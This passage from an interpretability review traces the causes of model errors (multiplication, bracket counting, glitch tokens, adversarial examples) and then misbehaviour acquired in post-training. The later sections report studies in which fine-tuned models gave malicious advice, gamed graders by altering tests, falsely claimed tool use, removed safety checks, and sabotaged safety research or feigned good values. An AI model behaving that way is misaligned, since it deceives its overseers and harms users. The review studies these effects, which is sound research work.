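Bai and colleagues ran an unusually well-controlled version of this comparison. They trained two small transformers from scratch on the same 80,800 multiplication problems, each with two layers of four attention heads. One network's training data contained only the problems and answers. The other's also included worked steps at first, and the researchers removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data until only the problems and answers remained.

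The network trained with worked steps reached perfect accuracy after 13 passes. The other network got about 1 per cent right even on the problems it had trained on, so it was not memorising them. Its accuracy on individual digits levelled off at about 81 per cent and was no better after 60 passes.

To see what the failing network lacked, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a_i and b_j. The calculation for digit *k* of the answer is then

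s_k = Σ a_i·b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k,

ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1),

where r_(k−1) is the carry from the previous digit. The last digit of ĉ_k goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry. In 8331 × 5015, digit 3 of the answer uses four products: 5, 0, 3 and 40. These add up to 48, and a carry of 1 makes 49, so the network should write 9 and carry 4.

The carry depends on earlier products, so digit 0 depends on one product, digit 3 on ten, and digit 6 on all sixteen. Bai and colleagues call these long-range dependencies because the network has to combine digits from many places in the text.

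The successful network's first-layer heads store the products, and its second-layer heads retrieve them. For the answer's hundreds digit, for example, the second-layer heads read one product from the position of the second factor's units digit and two more from the position of its hundreds digit.

Two tests showed that the failing network lacked this information. The researchers changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The effects matched the arithmetic in the successful network, but in the failing one the middle digits of the answer did not depend on the earlier digits of the factors as they should have. The researchers also fitted a linear formula to predict ĉ_k from each network's activations, and it was much more accurate for the successful network.

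The networks also represented digits differently. In the successful one, the ten digits formed the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The failing one showed no obvious pattern. A comparison can turn up several differences like this, and an experiment is needed to show which of them matter.

### Why training stalled, and what repaired it

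Once the failing network had learned digits 0, 1, 2 and 7, almost all the remaining loss came from digits 3 to 6. Those digits therefore received nearly all the gradient, but their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. This describes the stall more than it explains it. One possible reason for the stall is that storing products doesn't help until later heads read them, and those heads have nothing useful to read until the products are stored. Singh and colleagues found a similar dependence between the parts of an induction head, but their network eventually overcame it.

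The ease of digit 7, the highest, is hard to explain by distance alone, since this digit also depends on all sixteen products. It is probably easy because the network writes it last and, during training, receives the other seven correct digits as input. For example, a number in the 5,000s times a number in the 3,000s lies between 15 million and 24 million, so if the second digit from the left is 7, the first must be 1.

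Bai and colleagues repaired the network, without any worked steps, by also training it to predict the running sum ĉ_k. The full loss was

L = L_text + λ · (average squared error in predicting ĉ_k),

where L_text is the ordinary loss and λ sets the weight of the new term. Two heads in the second layer now had to carry enough information for a linear formula to recover the running sum. The network reached 99 per cent accuracy, and digit 5 was the last it learned.

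The repaired network also stored and retrieved products, but one of its heads attended to all the necessary digits at once, which the researchers had not seen in the network trained with worked steps. The two successful networks therefore don't use exactly the same mechanism. Both clearly have access to the running sum, so lack of that access is a safer explanation of the failure than lack of one particular attention pattern.

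### Different comparisons, different causes

The dispute over the cause also depends on which model the failing transformer is compared with. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* argues that researchers should have started from what multiplication requires instead of from the transformer. Its grid-based model needs only local steps, and compared with that model, the failing transformer has the wrong layout and architecture. But the failing transformer has the same architecture as one trained on worked steps, and differs from it in having lacked that guidance during training. Both explanations can be true, but the comparison between transformers is more useful to someone who has to use one.

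Neither comparison explains which wrong digits the network writes. If the 81 per cent figure covers all eight digits of the answer, the network gets an average of about one and a half digits wrong per problem, and its middle digits are right far more often than they would be by chance. Something in the network, perhaps a heuristic, must be estimating them. In medicine, de Canson similarly distinguishes a nutrient deficiency, which is only a state of affairs, from the diseases associated with it. The lack of a running sum explains why the middle digits are unreliable, but not why the network writes a 3 where it should write a 7. To find out, researchers would have to reverse-engineer the failing network, but Bai and colleagues concentrated on the successful one.

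Researchers could not have explained the failure this way until someone found a way to train a transformer to multiply. When every available network makes the same mistake, they have no successful one to compare it with. They can still guess what is missing and try to supply it, but if the guess works, they will have built a successful network before explaining the failure.

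## Are the features behind errors too diffuse to trace?

The network that failed at multiplication still produced digits in the middle of each answer, and nobody has found what determined them. The cause may be diffuse, meaning that many components each contribute a little and no single component or small group accounts for the behaviour. If errors tend to be diffuse and correct behaviours don't, that would explain why researchers find circuits for correct behaviours and not for errors.

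### Forty small contributions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that forty heuristics each add 0.05 to the score of a wrong answer, for a total of 2.0, while the right answer scores 1.4, so the network gives the wrong answer. Ablating one heuristic lowers the wrong answer's score to 1.95, which is still 0.55 ahead. Ablating twelve produces a tie, so it takes thirteen to change the output. A researcher who removes each component on its own and watches only the output will conclude that none of them matters. The scores will show a change of 0.05, but this is easy to overlook among thousands of components with effects of about that size.

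Checkpoints can show when such an error appears, but no single component's formation date explains it. Suppose that one of these heuristics forms every 1,000 training steps and that the right answer's score stays at 1.4. The output turns wrong at step 29,000, when the 29th heuristic brings the wrong answer's total to 1.45. The 29th heuristic is no more responsible for the error than the 28 before it, and if they had formed in a different order, another one would have pushed the total past 1.4. Researchers could track the total instead, but first they would have to identify most of the forty heuristics.

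Other mechanisms also look diffuse but are easier to trace. The additive induction heads described earlier all contributed to the same task, but the strongest could do nearly all of it alone, so it was worth finding out when that head formed. A feature can also be spread across thousands of neurons and still be traced as a single direction, as seems to be true of some misbehaviour acquired in post-training.

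### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Arithmetic in language models comes close to the invented example. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how models such as Llama3-8B complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". It found neurons in the later MLP blocks that respond to simple patterns in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit, but it found no general procedure for subtraction. One neuron fires when the result lies between 150 and 180, which favours 158 but also nearby numbers. Others respond when, for example, one of the numbers is even or falls within a certain range. The model answers correctly when these small increases together give the right answer the highest score.

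For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these 3,200 neurons to a recognisable heuristic. When they ablated every neuron of one type, accuracy on the prompts that heuristic applied to, which started at 95 per cent, dropped by an average of 29 per cent. It didn't drop further partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer.

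To see why the method fails on some prompts, they compared 50 that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the failed prompts, which contradicted their first hypothesis that too few did. But in total, those heuristics contributed slightly less to the right answer. Some neurons don't fire on every prompt that fits their pattern, and others fire but contribute only weakly to the right answer.

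This explains little about any particular mistake. Nikankin and colleagues measured the equivalent of the 1.4 in the invented example, but not the 2.0. They can say that the right answer got less support than usual, but not why the model wrote one wrong number rather than another.

Their study of checkpoints is more encouraging. They followed Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they found with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually, with no sudden transition. At each checkpoint, the neurons that remained in the final set provided on average 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy. Ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

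So researchers can follow a diffuse mechanism through training if they know what its parts have in common. In this study they knew, because the sorting procedure checks whether a neuron favours the correct result for each pair of numbers. For an error, they have no such known result to check against. This part of the study also used only prompts that the model completed correctly at each checkpoint, so it doesn't show how the wrong answers developed.

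### Brackets that don't close

Language models that can write working programs still miscount closing brackets. After "print(str(str(571", the model should write three. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on artificial prompts of this kind. All seven were perfect when the answer was one or two brackets. Most did badly on three or four, and the GPT-2 models failed systematically on four, getting every prompt wrong.

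These models have a separate token for each number of closing brackets from one to four, so the task is to choose among four tokens. The researchers calculated which of the four each attention head and MLP neuron favoured by itself. In CodeLlama-7b, which has 1,024 heads, 27 heads were at least 70 per cent accurate for just one of the four bracket counts, six heads for two counts, and one head for all four. That head was more accurate by itself than the whole model, which averaged 96 per cent.

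Most components were unselective. For example, one neuron raised the scores of both three brackets and four brackets, so whenever it raised the right answer's score, it also raised a wrong one's. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models contain sound mechanisms for the task, but that a larger number of faulty ones overshadow them.

They tested this by multiplying the output of the most reliable heads by a number between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, boosting ten heads raised accuracy on four brackets from 0 to about 100 per cent, and five heads were enough for three brackets. Changing a few components can therefore correct a fault that is spread across many. Similarly, in the invented example, multiplying the right answer's score by 1.5 would raise it to 2.1, above the wrong answer's 2.0, even with all forty heuristics still in place.

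The success of the remedy doesn't prove that the fault is diffuse, because a large enough boost to the right answer would also overcome a single faulty head that contributed the whole 2.0. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would have needed to remove faulty components, singly and in groups, but their main experiments boosted reliable ones. Still, the large number of unselective components makes a diffuse fault more likely. The researchers also acknowledge that artificial prompts may have exaggerated how well the method works. On arithmetic, the method raised Pythia-6.9B's multiplication accuracy from 14 to 35 per cent but left GPT-2 XL unable to add.

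The result suggests that developmental researchers would do better to study when in training five or ten reliable heads formed, and why they never grew strong enough, since dating hundreds of unselective components would explain little. They could do this for Pythia-6.9B, one of the seven models, because its checkpoints are public. But two sets of four heads, with no head in common, each repaired that model, so there may be no unique set to date.

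### Interference between features

Many small contributions can also add up inside a single layer. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions can't then all be at right angles, so each one overlaps a little with others. If feature *i* has activity a_i and direction v_i, a later component that looks for feature *j* reads

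a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), over all other features *i*.

The second term is interference. Suppose 100 other features each have an activity of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.05 with feature *j*. Each adds only 0.01, but together they add 1.0, and the network behaves as though feature *j* were strongly present.

Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps interference small, but an attacker can choose inputs that increase it. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, with changes that are too small to alter what a person sees in it but make the network misclassify it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to such examples more than tripled as superposition formed in small networks, but draws no firm conclusion about how far superposition accounts for adversarial examples in practice.

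Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that more superposition made small networks more vulnerable to attacks, and that training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, a strong attack activated about 351 features in the last group of layers, compared with 126 for unaltered images, as one would expect if attacks work through many small contributions. But the researchers could not control superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test directly whether it causes the errors there.

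The best evidence about causes in training comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small classifiers on artificial data and varied which features tended to occur together. When features were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged them differently, and an attack designed for one network worked on another only 5 per cent of the time. When features co-occurred in a strong overall pattern, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. Without superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

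This is a tested cause in the training data, which few explanations of any behaviour include. No one had to single out a component to find it, because the explanation concerned the arrangement of all the features together. Researchers could in principle use checkpoints to find when that arrangement formed, though Stevinson and colleagues studied only finished networks.

It is less clear how much this explains outside artificial data. In image classifiers that had to compress ten classes into two dimensions, interference predicted the structure of attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary. Adversarial examples also fit the definition of a systematic error only loosely, because an attacker builds them to exploit a network's weaknesses. Interference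 might also cause mistakes on ordinary inputs, but these experiments don't show that it does.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The usual tool for finding features may make small contributions harder to see. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activation = Σ a_i f_i + residue.

Some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features (8, 16 or 32 in Gorton and Lewis's experiments), and whatever these fail to capture ends up in the residue. Gorton and Lewis note that when superposition is dense, an autoencoder will sometimes leave out small activations. They were explaining why reconstructions get worse rather than why networks make mistakes, but the two could be connected. Suppose the forty heuristics of the invented example all act at one layer, and 32 stronger features are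 active on the same input. An autoencoder that keeps 32 features could then leave all forty heuristics in the residue, and the features a researcher recovered would give the right answer even though the network gives the wrong one.

The features behind errors may be too diffuse to trace, and this would be fairly easy to check. Researchers could replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and see whether a systematic error disappears while correct behaviour survives. If so, the error depended on something the reconstruction left out.

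Features are also hard to follow through training. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as one failure mode of sparse autoencoders. If a feature seems to be missing from an earlier checkpoint, the autoencoder trained on that checkpoint may just have failed to find it.

### Errors with a known location

Some errors can be traced to a single token. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually gets its vocabulary from a separate body of text before the language model is trained. A string can be common enough in that text to become a token but rarely appear in the model's own training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits Rumbelow and Watkins with the first systematic account of such tokens, in 2023. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not correctly repeat these tokens, the most famous of which is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

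Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, show that the fault is visible in one place, the token's embedding. In models with separate input and output embeddings, a training step changes a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in the batch, apart from weight decay. The input embedding of a token the model never sees therefore stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. In OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, embedding-based measures closely tracked how often the model had seen each token, from the rarest to the most common.

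Land and Bartolo then prompted models to repeat the suspect tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. Comparing two of the models comes close to an experiment on the cause, because they share a tokenizer but learned from different text. GPT-NeoX 20B, which learned from the same collection of text as the tokenizer, had only 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo had 178.

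This is a good explanation by the standard applied to other errors, because it includes a location, a cause in the data and a reasonable test. It doesn't include a date when the error formed, because the model never learned the token. It also doesn't explain which strange output a given token will trigger, since that depends on how the rest of the network processes a meaningless embedding.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *GlitchPatch* that the problem persists in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In ten open models, they repaired 85 per cent of faulty tokens by replacing each one with a sequence of ordinary tokens for the same string, without changing any weights. However, they use a much broader definition of a faulty token, which includes any token that a model can't repeat, spell or count the letters of. This covers 17 per cent of the vocabulary in one Llama model,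 and many of those tokens are probably not under-trained.

### Mistakes that models share

Different language models often make the same mistakes, which would be surprising if errors built up from small accidents peculiar to each network. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In the other, with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more than others, and more accurate models agreed more even when their developers and architectures differed.

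Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that one wrong option attracts 70 per cent of wrong answers and the other two attract 15 per cent each. Two models that chose wrong answers independently with these odds would agree about 54 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). Their agreement would then be partly due to the question.

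Other studies also give reason for caution. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models on estimation problems. It lists three possible causes without choosing between them: similar training text, the way the problems were constructed, and mistakes in the answer key. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on a single model.

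Answer letters can't explain agreement on forecasts, because a model answers those with a probability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters, so some common cause seems likely.

Errors can have a common cause even if the mechanism behind them is diffuse. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers with different seeds developed similar patterns of interference, apparently because the same classes share visual features in the data. Shared errors therefore count only against the version of the diffuse explanation based on accidents of a particular training run. If many models make the same mistake, researchers can make progress even without a list of the components involved. They can look for something the models' training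 data have in common, change it in a small model's training data, and see whether the mistake goes away.

### Which errors are diffuse?

Diffuseness best explains errors in which other components outweigh a sound mechanism, most clearly the bracket errors. It may also explain errors from heuristics, but only where a network relies on many of them at once, as in arithmetic. Matching a verb to the nearest noun, by contrast, is one simple rule that a few attention heads might carry out.

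When a mechanism never formed, its absence isn't diffuse, and for under-trained tokens it has an exact location. What the model does instead may be diffuse, as with the multiplication network's middle digits. None of this evidence suggests that diffuseness is the main obstacle to tracing behaviour that training wrongly rewarded.

Correct behaviour can be as diffuse as errors. In Llama3-8B, the same kinds of heuristic neurons contribute to both right and wrong sums. Correct addition is more diffuse in this general language model than in the network built for study, which was trained only on addition modulo 113 and needed just five frequencies.

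One reason to expect errors to be somewhat more diffuse is that gradient descent pushes hardest against the components that do the most harm. If nothing else depends on either component, one that adds 2.0 to a wrong answer's score will be under about forty times as much pressure as one that adds 0.05. Large sources of error should therefore shrink first, and those that remain after training should tend to be small or useful elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this. A simple test would be to count the components that researchers must remove to change an answer (thirteen in the invented example) and compare the counts for right and wrong answers that a model gives with equal confidence.

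Without such a comparison, diffuseness looks more like a property of unselected behaviour in general than of errors. If so, it contributes to the asymmetry mainly because researchers have chosen mostly correct behaviours that were likely to have compact circuits.

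## Can misbehaviour acquired in post-training be traced to its origin?

Most public series of checkpoints end before post-training. But a fine-tuning run may take only a few dozen steps, so researchers can save their own checkpoints and repeat the run with different data. They have done this most thoroughly for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

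### The original finding

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued for enslaving humans when asked questions unrelated to code, while a copy fine-tuned on secure code did not.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o. On the original study's eight main questions, 7.5 per cent of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2 per cent for the secure-code model. The effect was large for "What is your wish?" and tiny for "I feel bored". They also point out that Betley and colleagues had picked these eight questions for their interesting answers. In the original study, the insecure-code version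 of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on the eight questions but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

A model that misbehaves in 6 or even 20 per cent of its answers is not making a systematic error in the strict sense, because most of its answers to the same question are fine. But the increase in misbehaviour from almost nothing does recur, and the studies below try to explain it.

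### What changes inside the model

The best-known account of the mechanism is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that traced name completion in GPT-2 small). The paper first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produces the effect, just as training on bad code does. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice.

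They then looked for the features responsible:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features.
2. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
3. They "steered" the model with each of these, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations as the model runs.
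4. They kept the ten features that most strongly produced misalignment when added to the original model. Subtracting these from the fine-tuned models reduced it.

The strongest of the ten features activates on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's rules by asking it to play a role. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

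One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during initial training, because its training text contains many kinds. If fine-tuning then rewards bad advice about cars, strengthening the features that represent a villain is a quick way to lower the loss. Those features also contribute to other villainous behaviour, so the model starts to misbehave in ways unrelated to cars.

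An experiment with reinforcement learning supports this. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, which is much less information about how to behave than fine-tuning on written answers provides, so the broad behaviour must be easy to reach from where the model starts. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

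*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering with one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had this effect.

These experiments show that a persona feature can cause misalignment, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes it through that feature. In the four open models, the features that fine-tuning strengthened most were not the most effective for steering. In two of the models, subtracting the feature that most easily produced misalignment did not remove the misalignment across all the kinds of fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues also say that researchers may need to study circuits to learn how these features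 lead to behaviour.

### Three shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, have come closest to finding such an origin. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. For each copy they computed a misalignment direction, the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers to the same questions. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations in that direction.

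The researchers ranked 368 heads this way for each copy, and three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If the lists were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about 1 in 1,000. But the lists were not independent, because the copies came from the same model and the researchers computed every direction from the same answers, all written by the medical copy.

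A behavioural test is more convincing. The researchers replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | No change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
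| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers did not become less coherent. The replacement test provides good causal evidence for the financial and sports copies and weaker evidence for the medical one, but it used only nine prompts with 16 answers each. It also does not show what the three heads compute. Researchers can say which earlier token an induction head attends to and what it copies, but nobody has described these heads in that way. When they formed is also unknown, but researchers could find out by repeating the test on checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, which took only 337 to 397 steps.

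### Does a direction turn when misalignment begins?

Other researchers have looked for the moment of onset. Most of them fine-tune with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights *W* fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter:

W_new = W + s·BA,

where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices and *s* is a fixed scale. In the smallest version, rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row. For an input *x*, the adapter then adds s(A·x)B to the layer's output, which is some amount of the one direction *B*.

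Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix is enough to produce emergent misalignment. Two vectors then contain everything the model learned in fine-tuning, so researchers can follow the learning as it happens. As *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises the result, the model learns the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The transition is visible in the adapter's weights and in how misalignment changes when the adapter is scaled. If this holds generally, a kind of misbehaviour would arise through the sort of phase transition that developmental interpretability in the narrow sense is meant to find.

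Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound financial advice, then on the risky advice again, and also ran the phases in the opposite order. To detect a turn they used the same measure as Turner and colleagues. If *v* is one of the adapter's vectors, the measure at step *t* is

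cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t).

The score is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and 1 if it reverses direction.

The score jumped at about step 200 of the first phase, but not in the later phases. It did not track the rate of misaligned answers, and it rose and fell throughout training whether the model was getting better or worse. Rao and colleagues conclude that no reproducible internal transition predicts the onset of misalignment.

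That is a fair description of their runs, but it doesn't refute the earlier claim. They found a turn in the first phase, where Turner and colleagues would expect one. The later phases started from an adapter that was already large, and there is no obvious reason why it should turn in the same way again. The comparison with behaviour is also shaky. The jump comes from the rank-1 runs, but the misalignment rates that the paper cites beside it come from runs with a larger, rank-32 adapter (possibly just a slip in the reference). The jump and the change in behaviour also need not coincide. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* also summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, who found that behaviour changed well after the gradient, the size of the updates that training calls for, had peaked.

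Rao and colleagues also found that about 40 examples of sound advice at first seemed to cure the misaligned model, and further training on risky advice did not make it misaligned again. Then they noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the cured model again. They say in their abstract that the rapid cure itself largely disappeared, but the results they describe mainly show that it was no longer permanent. Wang and colleagues had also found a quick cure, using about 120 examples of secure code, and the lengths of their answers would be worth checking too.

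### How late does misalignment appear?

Schreiber and Goldstein looked only at behaviour, but in far more models. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, nearly all with two random seeds, and saved checkpoints along the way. Another language model scored each model's completions of 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model counted as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained for the same time on secure code.

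By this standard, 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed became misaligned. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. For each of the seven cases, the researchers found the last checkpoint before misalignment and measured how much the model had learned of its task, which was writing insecure code. The average was 93 per cent. In five cases it was at least 90 per cent, so stopping there would have avoided the misalignment with little loss of learning. In the other two cases it was 75 and 87 per cent. One DeepSeek model had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40.

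Schreiber and Goldstein infer that misalignment comes from training for too long, but their second experiment limits this conclusion. When they fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 per cent of the task. Stopping early never avoided misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of the task learning. They suggest that medical advice is too close in meaning to the test sentences, many of which are about harm. If so, whether a model learns the task before it becomes misaligned depends on the data and the test, and isn't a general law.

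What counts as "before" also depends on how safety and task learning are measured. A checkpoint counts as safe if its difference from the secure-code copy is not statistically significant, so a smaller test would have counted more checkpoints as safe. The task score may also reach its maximum while the model is still learning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually rose steadily as the training loss fell. They trained on risky financial advice with several schedules for the learning rate (the size of the training steps), but none produced a model that learned the advice equally well while staying better aligned.

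Evidence also suggests that the model changes internally before its behaviour does. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) defined seven directions in four models, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint they measured how far the model's average activation had moved along each direction since fine-tuning began. They used some datasets to learn which movements accompanied misalignment, then tested the method on three others. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were misaligned by their threshold. The method missed about 4 of these and wrongly flagged about 5 of the other 251. In 20 of the 24 runs that became misaligned, it flagged the misalignment by the time the behaviour crossed the threshold.

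This method measures accumulated distance, so it doesn't need a sudden turn. In two of the four models, fine-tuning on school mathematics moved the model in much the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but less far, so distance was nearly all that separated a harmful run from a harmless one. The internal evidence for a gradual build-up is therefore currently better than the evidence for a phase transition, although it is a statistical prediction and doesn't identify a mechanism.

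The two sceptical studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. "Overtrained, Not Misaligned" is about when behaviour changes relative to the task, mainly in models trained on code. "An Emergent Mirage" is about whether the adapter changes abruptly, in one model trained on financial advice. Misalignment in the second study rose soon after the risky data began, which is compatible with the first study once its medical runs are considered. Both teams reproduced emergent misalignment. The real disagreement is between Rao and colleagues and Turner and colleagues. Settling it would require measuring behaviour and the adapter's turn at the same checkpoints in rank-1 runs with different seeds.

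### Where do the personas come from?

If fine-tuning only strengthens features that already exist, it can't be their origin. To trace them further back, Vetter and colleagues ran one million web documents through the four models and recorded which documents most strongly activated the features that had caused misalignment. These were often descriptions of villains from fan pages, accounts of domination and abuse, or sarcastic opinion pieces.

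They then tested whether such documents alone could produce misalignment. They fine-tuned three models on human-written documents recast as answers to invented questions, with the content and tone kept. The models became incoherent more often than misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was under 5 per cent, in a run where a third of the answers made little sense. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.8 per cent misaligned answers, and most answers stayed coherent. In Gemma 3 the highest rate was 10.4 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for questions and answers based on random documents with the same settings. Both the subject matter and the form evidently contribute.

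It is unsettled whether fine-tuning on human writing can cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment after fine-tuning GPT-4o on human data only when the model had also become incoherent, and they think this is probably a different effect. But Zhang and colleagues report broad misalignment from fine-tuning on human answers to chemistry questions on Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers had a stronger effect, but even the most upvoted caused some misalignment, which is hard to explain as the model adopting a villainous persona.

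Vetter and colleagues say that their link to web text is correlational. A document that activates a feature need not have helped to form it, and nobody outside the companies knows which documents the four models learned from. Training a model on text without the villains would test the link directly, but this was beyond their budget. The web documents came from a corpus assembled for Olmo, a family of models with public data and checkpoints, so a cheaper step would be to look for the toxic persona feature in those checkpoints and find out when it appears. This would be developmental interpretability in the ordinary sense.

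### Misalignment from reward hacking

Developers don't usually train models on insecure code deliberately, but they do use reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In these tasks, a model can sometimes get the reward by cheating (reward hacking), for example by altering the tests that check its code.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare two copies of a model from the o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks. One copy was trained with a grader that did not detect altered tests, and by the end of training this copy cheated about 80 per cent of the time. The other had a stricter grader and hardly cheated. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the main evaluation, but the cheating model was more likely to claim that it had used tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of a goal. Both tendencies grew during its training and shrank during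 the other model's.

This comparison is a strong test of the cause because the grader was the only intended difference between the two runs. The evidence about mechanism comes from a different model, a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating. In that copy, the researchers found a deception feature that is active on conversations where one character lies to another. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o increased its false claims about tools. Nobody has shown that o3-mini uses the same feature, so the explanation has all four parts, but they come from two different models.

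In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a setting closer to real training. They taught a model about possible cheats, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, including some that gave it a chance to sabotage safety research or feign good values.

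In the most informative runs, the prompt told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not follow. The reward and the cheating were much the same with and without this instruction, so neither can be the whole cause. A plausible explanation, in line with the persona account, is that cheating is the behaviour of a dishonest character only when it goes against instructions. The experiment does not identify the features or heads that make this difference.

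### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a developer tracing an unwanted habit. It explains why OpenAI's models had started to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The habit was almost harmless and barely counts as misbehaviour, but OpenAI hadn't intended it, and tracing it posed the same problem as tracing a more serious fault.

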